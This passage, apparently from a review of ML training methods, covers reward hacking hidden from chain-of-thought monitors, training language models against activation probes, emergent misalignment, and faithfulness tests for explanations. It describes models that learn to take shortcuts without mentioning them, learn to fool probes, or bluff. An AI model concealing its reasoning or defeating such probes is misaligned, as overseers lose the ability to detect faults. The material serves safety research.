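Here $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model would write an announcement of an exploit in one response out of 1,000, and the new model writes one in half of its responses. Each announcement then adds about $\beta\log 500$, or $6.2\beta$, to the penalty. The exploit also adds to the penalty because it departs from the earlier model's behaviour, but it brings a reward that can make up for this. The announcement brings no reward, so the new model can get a higher reward, net of the penalty, by keeping the exploit and writing the kind of reasoning the earlier model would have written.

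Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, saw a difference of this kind in a small study. They told language models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning matched what it did when it was trained without a KL penalty, but not when it was trained with one. The comparison involved only two runs, so it justifies a larger test more than a change of practice. Without the penalty, nothing stops the model from drifting away from its earlier version in other, unwanted ways.

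One could also apply the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's term in the update, not the reasoning's. The grader then no longer affects the reasoning directly, but it can still affect it indirectly because the same weights produce both. The correction is also weaker, because training can no longer discourage the plan that produced the bad answer.

Whichever rewards developers choose, they can track

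$$P(\text{reasoning does not mention the shortcut}\mid\text{model took the shortcut})$$

throughout training. The condition is essential. If a model mentions shortcuts less often, it may be taking fewer of them or hiding more, and only cases in which the output proves that it took one can separate the two. In Google's run this share more than tripled while the vocabulary of hacking declined. The check requires tasks with planted shortcuts that leave a visible trace, as well as repeated tests of intermediate versions of the model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests of how well reasoning supports monitoring, which reduces the work of building such tasks. Developers have to keep the results out of the reward, or the model will learn to mention shortcuts in the test tasks and nowhere else.

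## Training language models on signals from their internal activations

A penalty on written reasoning can teach a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, might be harder to distort because the model produces its answer from them. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier that estimates one property, such as whether a statement is false, from the activations. The simplest kind is

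$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ come from labelled examples. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher runs the model on statements marked true or false, records $h$ each time, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the false ones. The language model itself does not change.

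A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most false statements in its examples contain obscure names, it may detect obscure names rather than falsehood, and training the language model on the probe would then teach the model to avoid those names.

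Developers can use a probe in training in three ways:

- As a reward, the probe scores the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
- As a filter or guide for data, it scores existing examples before training starts, and developers remove some of them or change how strongly they count.
- As a direction to suppress, the weights $w$ define a direction among the activations, and fine-tuning (further training on new data) blocks or penalises activity along it.

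These uses differ in whether and how training can change the score without changing the model's behaviour. If the penalty is computed from the model's own activations, training can change those activations directly. If the probe is applied to a separate, frozen copy of the model, training can change the score only by changing the text given to that copy. If the score comes from running a frozen copy on fixed examples, training cannot change it.

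### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. Two probes learned from these labels, one to locate claims and the other to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma received a new prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, having learned from Gemini's grades of earlier attempts. The reward was

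$$R = r_{\text{legible}}\cdot r_{\text{relevant}}\cdot p,$$

where $p$ is the score from the retraction or correction probe, and the original Gemma judged whether the response was legible and relevant. Because the terms multiply, garbled text that scored 0.95 on the probe would still earn almost nothing. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text.

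After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, 35 from corrections inserted as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from those corrections resolving the flagged claims. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them. Most of the improvement therefore requires probes to keep running after training. Without reinforcement learning, adding the monitoring probes and inserted corrections to the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

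The 10-point improvement seems to be real. Gemini counted the hallucinations, so a model that had only learned to evade detection by the probes would not have scored better. The trained model also made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so if it consistently misjudged certain false claims, neither the training nor the count would catch them. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

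Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes stayed accurate by using them to choose the best of 32 corrections, applying them to activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same, so the probes could still rank corrections after training, although this comparison used only one training run. The monitoring probes, which training did not optimise, also worked on the trained model's activations. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims.

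The method's main attraction is its low cost. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Reading Gemma's activations with probes also worked better than asking it to grade its own corrections. When each method was used to choose among 256 corrections from the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's written grades.

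### Scoring preference data before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used internal signals to decide what a model should learn from a fixed dataset. Their main dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The model can also learn any unwanted qualities in the preferred response, such as flattery or excessive formatting.

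To find such lessons in advance, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped related features and compared how often each group appeared in preferred and rejected responses. A person could then review the groups and choose which lessons to discourage. The predicted changes in features closely matched the actual changes after DPO, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, $R^2$ was 0.58. The researchers correctly predicted that Dolci would make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

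To correct this, they computed a refusal direction for each model from the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The score $s$ of a response measured how far its activations pointed in this direction. They calculated every score once from a frozen copy of the model before DPO, then tried three corrections.

Filtering removed up to 5% of the examples, namely those where the rejected response scored much higher on refusal than the preferred one. Reward shaping kept every example but added the scores to the DPO loss:

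$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^{+}-s^{-})\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ sets its scale, $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the standardised refusal scores of the two responses, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The size of the training signal is

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta-\lambda(s^{+}-s^{-})\big).$$

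At the start, $\Delta$ is zero, so without the correction every example has a signal of $0.5\beta$. With $\lambda=-2$, the signal is only $0.12\beta$ for an example in which compliance is preferred to refusal, with a score difference of −1, and $0.88\beta$ for one in which refusal is preferred, with a difference of +1. Reward shaping thus weakens the signal from examples that teach the unwanted behavior and strengthens the signal from those that teach the opposite, whereas filtering can only remove examples. The scores are constants, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing its activations to affect the probe's output.

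Steering, the third correction, does change the activations during training. It pushes them away from refusal while the model learns from selected preferred responses, so the model has to compensate by developing a stronger tendency to refuse.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of responses on safety tests that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The table shows each correction at its best setting, which favors the methods that the researchers tried at several strengths.

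| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
| Steering | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| Filtering | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

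Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models, and general test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the best of the methods at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The table supports the claim about refusing harmful requests better than the claim about answering harmless ones. With reward shaping, the OLMo 7B model failed to answer about one harmless request in five, compared with one in fifty after ordinary DPO. Filtering had a smaller effect on harmful responses but preserved more answers to harmless requests.

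The researchers checked whether the refusal direction still worked by adding it to or subtracting it from the trained models' activations. After filtering and reward shaping, this changed the rate of refusals much as it had in the original model. After steering, the direction had less effect, even when the researchers recalculated it from the trained model, probably because the model had learned to counteract the steering. A different version of steering, which pushes activations towards refusal on the rejected responses, preserved the direction better and worked better on Tulu, with 8.8% harmful responses. These checks show that the direction still influences behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of a probe's accuracy.

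The methods were much less successful with narrow behaviours. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, DPO raised the number of invented web links from 37 to 412. The strongest reward shaping lowered this only to 399, and a simple text filter that removed preferred responses containing links lowered it to 354. Reward shaping undid a little under half of the increase in excessive praise in answers about physics. Removing the cluster of examples linked to recognising benchmarks did not lower the recognition rate, which was 28% with this filter and 25% without it.

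Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to overlap between concepts. Their formula treats the reward as a sum of separate concepts, but flattery about physics overlaps with flattery in general. Similarly, a correction aimed at bold text also reduced tables and emojis. Single features from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less of the target behaviour, perhaps because bold text in different contexts activates different features. Scoring the data in advance protects the probe from distortion but does not ensure that it measures the right concept.

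### Suppressing a direction during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers need to keep the training data but prevent a side effect. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) tries to prevent such side effects by removing an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the model computes its output from

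$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The change sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to zero. Suppose a model could fit the bad financial advice either by learning a narrow rule about finance or by strengthening a general tendency to give harmful answers. If $v$ captures the general tendency, strengthening that tendency no longer improves the fit, so the model has to learn the narrow rule. The developer stops removing the component once fine-tuning ends, and the tendency should be about as weak as it was at the start. CAFT acts on the model being trained, so it works only while $v$ still captures the concept in that model.

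Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, test a closely related method that penalises the unwanted features instead of removing them. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice without any protection, which produced a misaligned model for comparison. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed and kept 20 that could both cause misbehaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then restarted from the original model with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it is

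$$L_{\text{block}} = \max\big(0,\; z_{\text{trained}}-z_{\text{frozen}}\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity in the model being trained or in a frozen copy. If the frozen copy has an activity of 0.5, a rise to 0.8 costs 0.09, but a fall to 0.3 costs nothing. The frozen copy serves only as a reference, and the penalty acts directly on the trained model's activations, as Dreyer and colleagues' penalty does in image models.

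Without the penalty, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40% on questions outside finance. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Across six fine-tuning domains, the researchers found a setting that reduced misalignment by 93% on average, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers and about 4% less success at the narrow task. Penalising randomly chosen features did not give this protection, so the choice of features mattered, much as the content of human annotations did for some image classifiers.

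Those results come from one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, so the cause lay at or before that layer. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but a new search at that layer found features beyond the original 20 that could control the misbehaviour.

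Stopping training early may be a simpler remedy than *BLOCK-EM*, which needs an unprotected training run and a search for features before the protected run can begin. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. For models whose developers do not provide intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A method that suppresses a direction should at least outperform these alternatives.

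### The dispute over Goodfire's proposal

In early 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed making internal signals a regular part of training. It describes the usual process as guesswork, in which developers train a model, look for unwanted effects, adjust the data and try again. For example, training on mathematics solutions written in pirate language teaches a model both mathematics and pirate speech, and developers normally have to accept both. Under Goodfire's alternative, "intentional design", interpretability tools would show which features each example is about to strengthen, and developers could keep the mathematics and leave out the pirate speech.

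The strongest argument for the proposal is that developers cannot anticipate every unwanted lesson in a large dataset, so they would do better to see what the model is about to learn than to discover it afterwards. Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail. The model learns to fool a probe if a penalty passes training signals straight through it. Deleting the pirate direction from each update also fails, because the model eventually finds another way to represent pirate speech. The company therefore looks for methods that do not oppose what the data teach, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the updates). It offers the hallucination experiment as evidence that this can work.

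Critics replied that developers will need to read models' activations for audits. If training penalises only bad answers, an auditor can still look for the fault in the written reasoning, and if it also penalises the reasoning, the auditor can look at the activations. But if training penalises suspicious activations and they disappear, the model may have improved or the reading may have stopped working, and the auditor has no further internal record to check. This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds even if such training usually works. Because training can produce models in which these readings miss the problems they are meant to detect, a clean result would be ambiguous when the stakes were high.

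The critics also worried about the burden of proof. A developer has a commercial reason to use a method that appears to stop reward hacking, and may assume that its probes still work unless somebody shows otherwise. In the critics' view, the developer should have to show that the probes still work before using the method.

Researchers who defended this work answered that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what people want. Developers already train on answers, which a model can also learn to fake, so a rule that permits this but forbids any use of activations in training needs evidence. Activations might also help specify things that answers cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. They added that "interpretability" covers many tools, and a method that breaks one may leave others intact. It is also not settled whether current tools are good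 enough for audits. They therefore want experiments on how much damage each kind of training does, and most of them distinguish this research from using the methods in the most advanced models now.

Their most useful argument is that an internal signal is more likely to survive training if the model can do well by behaving as intended. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss, so the probe then only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behavior is to learn. If defeating the probe is the only way to do well, the probe has to withstand all of the training pressure. In the hallucination experiment, Gemma could earn the reward by writing better corrections. The results of *BLOCK-EM* limit this argument, however. The model could follow the narrow rule about finance throughout, and it largely did during the first pass, but misalignment still returned with more training.

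The evidence so far supports a modest version of Goodfire's claim. Probes that read a frozen copy of the model remained useful through one fairly short course of training on factual accuracy. The evidence does not show that they would remain useful in training aimed at reducing deception, where a model might get more reward for looking honest than for being honest. These experiments also did not directly test the critics' prediction of damage to later audits, since none of them trained a model against a deception probe and then looked for deception with different tools.

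### Choosing where the probe reads

Freezing the model that the probe reads removes the most direct route to a misleading score, but it also gives up some of the information that made activations attractive as a training signal. The probe can use only what the frozen copy computes from the text it receives. Little is lost in the hallucination experiment, because whether a claim is false is a property of the text. But if the trained model behaves well because it recognises a test, that recognition occurs in its own activations and may be absent from the copy's.

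Another option is to keep the probe's weights fixed while the model changes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined such a probe in models that learned to bluff during reinforcement learning. The probe estimated whether the model could derive an answer from the prompt, and training did not use it. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the average score for underivable problems had become positive, which was supposed to mean "derivable", so the original threshold would have misclassified a typical underivable problem. A probe may therefore need recalibrating before an audit even if training did not use it.

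Acting on the training data gives the probe the strongest protection, but it works best when developers can identify the examples that teach the unwanted lesson. It cannot address a shortcut that the model first finds while exploring during reinforcement learning, because no examples of it exist in advance. Developers could score the new attempts with a frozen copy of the model and discard some, but the model's own text would then affect the scores again.

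Reserving some probes for audits addresses the critics' main concern only if those probes differ from the ones in training. Suppose training shifts the activations by a distance $a$ against a probe with direction $w$. A reserved probe whose direction $w'$ is at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ then changes by

$$a\cos\theta,$$

with both directions scaled to length 1. At 20 degrees, the reserved probe receives 94% of the shift, so it offers almost no independent check. At 60 degrees it receives half. Two probes that learned the same property from the same labels at the same layer may well be close together. Goodfire suggests using cheap tools in training and slower, more expressive ones in testing, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations. It concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent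 they can be.

Developers also have to keep audit results from guiding the training indirectly. Suppose an audit misses a faulty model 5% of the time, and a developer whose model fails the audit retrains it with different settings and tries again. If the retraining never fixes the fault and the misses are independent, the chance that a faulty model passes within 20 attempts is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer has then selected for a model that the audit misses, even though no probe appeared in the loss.

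Retraining the probe during training is the riskiest of these choices for later audits, although it can make the correction stronger. As the activations change, an updated probe finds the property again and training penalises it again. After many rounds, the model may no longer represent the property in a form that any similar probe can read. *BLOCK-EM* reports that after misalignment returned, a new search still found features that controlled it, so training against a fixed set had not made the problem unreadable. Restarting training with the old and new features penalised together kept misalignment lower. The researchers did this only once, so we don't know how many rounds a developer could run before a new search found nothing. It is safer to train a new probe after training has finished and use it only to inspect the model.

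## How to test whether a correction changed the model

Training optimises the guided method's explanations, so their agreement with the annotations afterwards shows only that the optimisation worked. If the explanations also look right on images from outside the training set, the change generalises, but the predictions may still depend on the shortcut.

The same caution applies to any measure that researchers use to choose settings. Dembinsky and colleagues found that which objective looked best could depend on whether they chose the penalty weight by shifted accuracy, reliance, plausibility or faithfulness. A test gives independent evidence only if researchers did not use it in training or tuning.

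### Five tests

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with random annotations | The gain comes from the penalty itself, not from what people marked | The shortcut partly survives correct annotations |
| Use a held-out explanation method | Only the guided explanation has changed | Both methods share a blind spot, or the shortcut lies inside the relevant region |
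| Show only the shortcut, or only the relevant part | The shortcut can still determine the answer | The shortcut matters only in combination with other evidence |
| Measure accuracy on ordinary and shifted data | Answers go wrong when the shortcut stops predicting the label | The reliance is too weak to change answers, or the shift leaves another shortcut intact |
| Delete the parts that an explanation ranks highest | The explanation does not match the model | The explanation correctly shows a model that relies on a shortcut |

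The comparison with random annotations is fair only if researchers tune both versions equally and repeat each several times. They also need to measure accuracy on shifted data. In visual question answering, random cues raised that accuracy as much as human ones did.

An explanation method held out for testing should work differently from the one used in training. For example, if the model was trained on input gradients, occlusion is a stricter check than integrated gradients.

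Partial inputs must not introduce new clues. To show a network only the background, Dembinsky and colleagues filled the item's place with the average colour, so that no cut-out remained. They also made the shortcut match the class in every shortcut-only image, so a network that relied entirely on the shortcut could reach 100%. Researchers should report both accuracies, not just the difference between them. In some of these experiments, a correction lowered accuracy on both shortcut-only and item-only images, so it did little to improve the model. The test can also miss interactions between the shortcut and the item. If a hospital tag changes how a model weighs signs in the lungs, the model might do well with the lungs alone and no better than chance with the tag alone, but adding the tag would still change some diagnoses.

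If accuracy falls on the ordinary test data but not on the shifted data, the model may only have given up the shortcut. If it falls on both, the correction has probably also made the real evidence harder to learn.

### Deletion tests

The two most common deletion measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers that explain their predictions by selecting words. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted and $r$ is the set of selected words, then

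$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without the selected words, and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.20 without the selected words and 0.85 for the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count as faithful. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a lower score means the selected words are closer to being sufficient.

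If an explanation scores every word, *ERASER* repeats the test with the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. It also tests a random ranking of the words for comparison. The table gives results for film reviews.

| Explanation | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Input gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
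| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's explanations agreed least with people's among the three real methods but had the best scores on both deletion measures, so plausibility would have been a poor guide to faithfulness here.

A deletion test checks whether an explanation matches what the model uses, even if the model uses the wrong evidence for the task. If a DecoyMNIST network relies entirely on the gray square and its heatmap highlights the square, deleting those 16 pixels removes the evidence for the prediction, and keeping only those pixels preserves it. The heatmap scores very well on both measures because it correctly identifies the pixels the network relies on, although the network should ignore them. A successful correction can worsen the scores, as it sometimes did in the experiment with clothing pasted onto photographs. Deletion tests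 can therefore help researchers decide whether to believe an explanation, but an explanation that passes may still show a model that needs correcting.

Deleting parts of an input also makes it unlike the training data, which may be enough to change the prediction. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a test that masks words is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. Similarly, Ying and colleagues trained networks with randomly removed boxes before comparing explanation methods for visual question answering. Even then, on CLEVR-XAI, removing the boxes that SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 3 percentage points, compared with 22 points for a simpler method that scores each box by the model's output when only that box remains. When testing a correction, researchers should train the corrected and uncorrected models with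 missing parts in the same way, or the comparison will partly measure how used each model is to incomplete inputs.

### A constructed example: two models with the same heatmap

In this constructed example, half of the patients have pneumonia. Let $u$ be 1 if an X-ray shows a sign of pneumonia in the lungs and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if it has a hospital tag and 0 otherwise. The lung sign agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The tag agrees with it in 95% of ordinary cases and 50% of shifted ones. Two models have the outputs

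$$f_A = u, \qquad f_B = 0.3u + 0.7\,(3s^2-2s^3),$$

and each diagnoses pneumonia if its output is above 0.5. The tag term in model B is the function from the earlier invented X-ray model, which has no slope with or without a tag, so all of the input gradient lies on the lungs in both models.

For comparison, suppose retraining with random annotation masks gives both methods 50% accuracy on shifted data. The integrated-gradient and deletion results are for an X-ray with both the sign and the tag, for which both models output 1.

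| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient on the lungs | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients on the lungs | 100% | 30% |
| Accuracy with the lungs only | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the tag only, always matching the diagnosis | 50% | 100% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Shifted accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Shifted gain over random annotations | 40 points | 0 points |
| Comprehensiveness of the input-gradient map | 1.0 | 0.3 |
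| Sufficiency of the input-gradient map | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Model B diagnoses pneumonia whenever there is a tag. The guided explanation doesn't reveal this, and model B looks better on ordinary accuracy. The deletion scores show that its input-gradient map is unfaithful, because removing the lungs only lowers the output from 1 to 0.7.

For model B, integrated gradients rank the tag highest. Scoring that explanation instead raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowers sufficiency from 0.7 to 0.3. This explanation is more faithful, but the model hasn't changed and still relies on the tag.

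### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

A correction can make a model's explanations look more faithful by one measure and less faithful by another. In VisFIS, comprehensiveness fell from 47.6 points for the uncorrected network to 26.5 after training on the human-marked boxes alone, and sufficiency fell from 34.7 to −6.7. A lower score indicates less faithful explanations for comprehensiveness but more faithful ones for sufficiency.

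*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such conflicts can occur even with perfect measurement. In its example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change an explanation predicts and the actual change, in this case when one feature is removed.

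| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each criterion because the features interact. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19.

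Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to ambiguity about what an explanation means. A highlighted region could mean that the prediction depends on it, that the region is enough for the prediction, or that changing it would alter the score by a stated amount. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and a heatmap doesn't show which one is intended. They reconstruct eight existing criteria from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They recommend reporting these choices and the reasons for them.

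For DecoyMNIST, a study could replace the square's shade with each of the other nine shades, record how much the probability of the predicted digit falls each time, and report both the largest fall and the average. Swapping the shades tests whether the shade affects the answer, and the average alone could hide one shade that changes it.

The choice also affects which faults people see. In a loan example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a list of the top two reasons leaves both out. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the list.

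*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This guards against picking a metric because its results are flattering, but researchers still have to explain which metric fits their study's purpose.

### Predicting shifted accuracy without shifted data

Tests on partial inputs would be especially useful if they could predict how well a model will do on shifted data that nobody has yet. Ying and colleagues examined whether they can, using three "right for the right reasons" metrics calculated on ordinary data. The first is the model's accuracy when given only the important boxes. The second is its average confidence, which should be low, when given only the unimportant boxes. The third is how often its prediction stays the same when random unimportant boxes are added to the important ones.

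They fitted formulas that predict shifted accuracy from these metrics, using 90 trained models at a time and testing on another 10. For the other datasets and for LXMERT, they fitted on 40 models and tested on 5. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual shifted accuracy in the test models.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy alone | With the three metrics | With average confidence |
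|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, CLEVR-XAI | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Main network, VQA-HAT | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Main network, GQA | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 0.898 | 0.859 | 0.858 |

Adding the metrics helped only on GQA, and only slightly. On CLEVR-XAI, it improved the fit to the 90 models (from 0.870 to 0.874) but not the predictions for new models, which is a sign of overfitting. So the metrics added no reliable information, though this doesn't mean they pointed in the wrong direction.

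One possible reason is that some of the models had trained on objectives very close to the metrics. Training for uncertainty cut average confidence on the unimportant boxes from 55% to 4%, and training for invariance with changed inputs raised the invariance metric from 78% to 93%, but neither improved shifted accuracy much. The metrics might be more informative about models that had not trained on such similar objectives.

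Ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well in VisFIS, which fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two across many image models and several kinds of shift, although the correlation was weaker on a set of tissue images and on some artificial distortions. In VisFIS, the shift changed the mix of questions, and both tests probably required much the same visual skills.

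The pattern can reverse when a shortcut is strong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy on coloured digits when many training labels were wrong and colour was a shortcut. Satellite images with noisy labels showed the same reversal, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. In experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, better shifted accuracy also often came with lower ordinary accuracy. The VisFIS result is therefore a good reason not to replace a shifted test with these metrics, but it gives little reason to rely on ordinary accuracy when correcting a known shortcut.

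### When the shortcut is unknown

Researchers can use random annotations, held-out explanation methods and deletion tests without identifying the shortcut. If they have an outline of the relevant part of the input, they can also test the model on that part alone. They can use data from another hospital as a shifted test if the unknown shortcut differs there. For a more targeted test, they need to find examples that contradict the shortcut or guess what it is.

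In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks in the training data for examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A fully trained model can classify most examples with the shortcut but has to fit these exceptions individually, so its predictions for them are more fragile. Kumar applies a fixed change to every input and records which predictions flip. This requires two passes through the model per example and no labels for the shortcut. Kumar tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. Giving the detected examples more influence in training raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Researchers could instead keep the detected examples out of training and use them as a rough shifted test, although some may be fragile only because they are difficult or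 mislabelled.

For text, *UNMASK* generates guesses about which shortcuts a classifier uses. A language model writes short true-or-false programs that detect surface patterns, and statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits the pattern out of each example while preserving the meaning, and the change in the classifier's probability shows whether it was using the pattern. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this test confirmed that the language model BERT used nine of ten patterns and the related RoBERTa used six. One pattern that was very strongly linked to the label affected neither model, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns had a significant effect. The method finds only shortcuts that a simple rule can express,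 and an edit may change more than its target.

Results are also noisy when few images contradict the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that validation sets contained too few such images for reliable tuning, and that an automatic tool for grouping heatmaps struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. If a shortcut matches the label in 99% of 1,000 validation images, only ten images contradict it. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on such images would score at most 30% or at least 70% about a third of the time by chance. If the shortcut matches the label in every available image, researchers need edited images or data from elsewhere to detect it from the model's accuracy.
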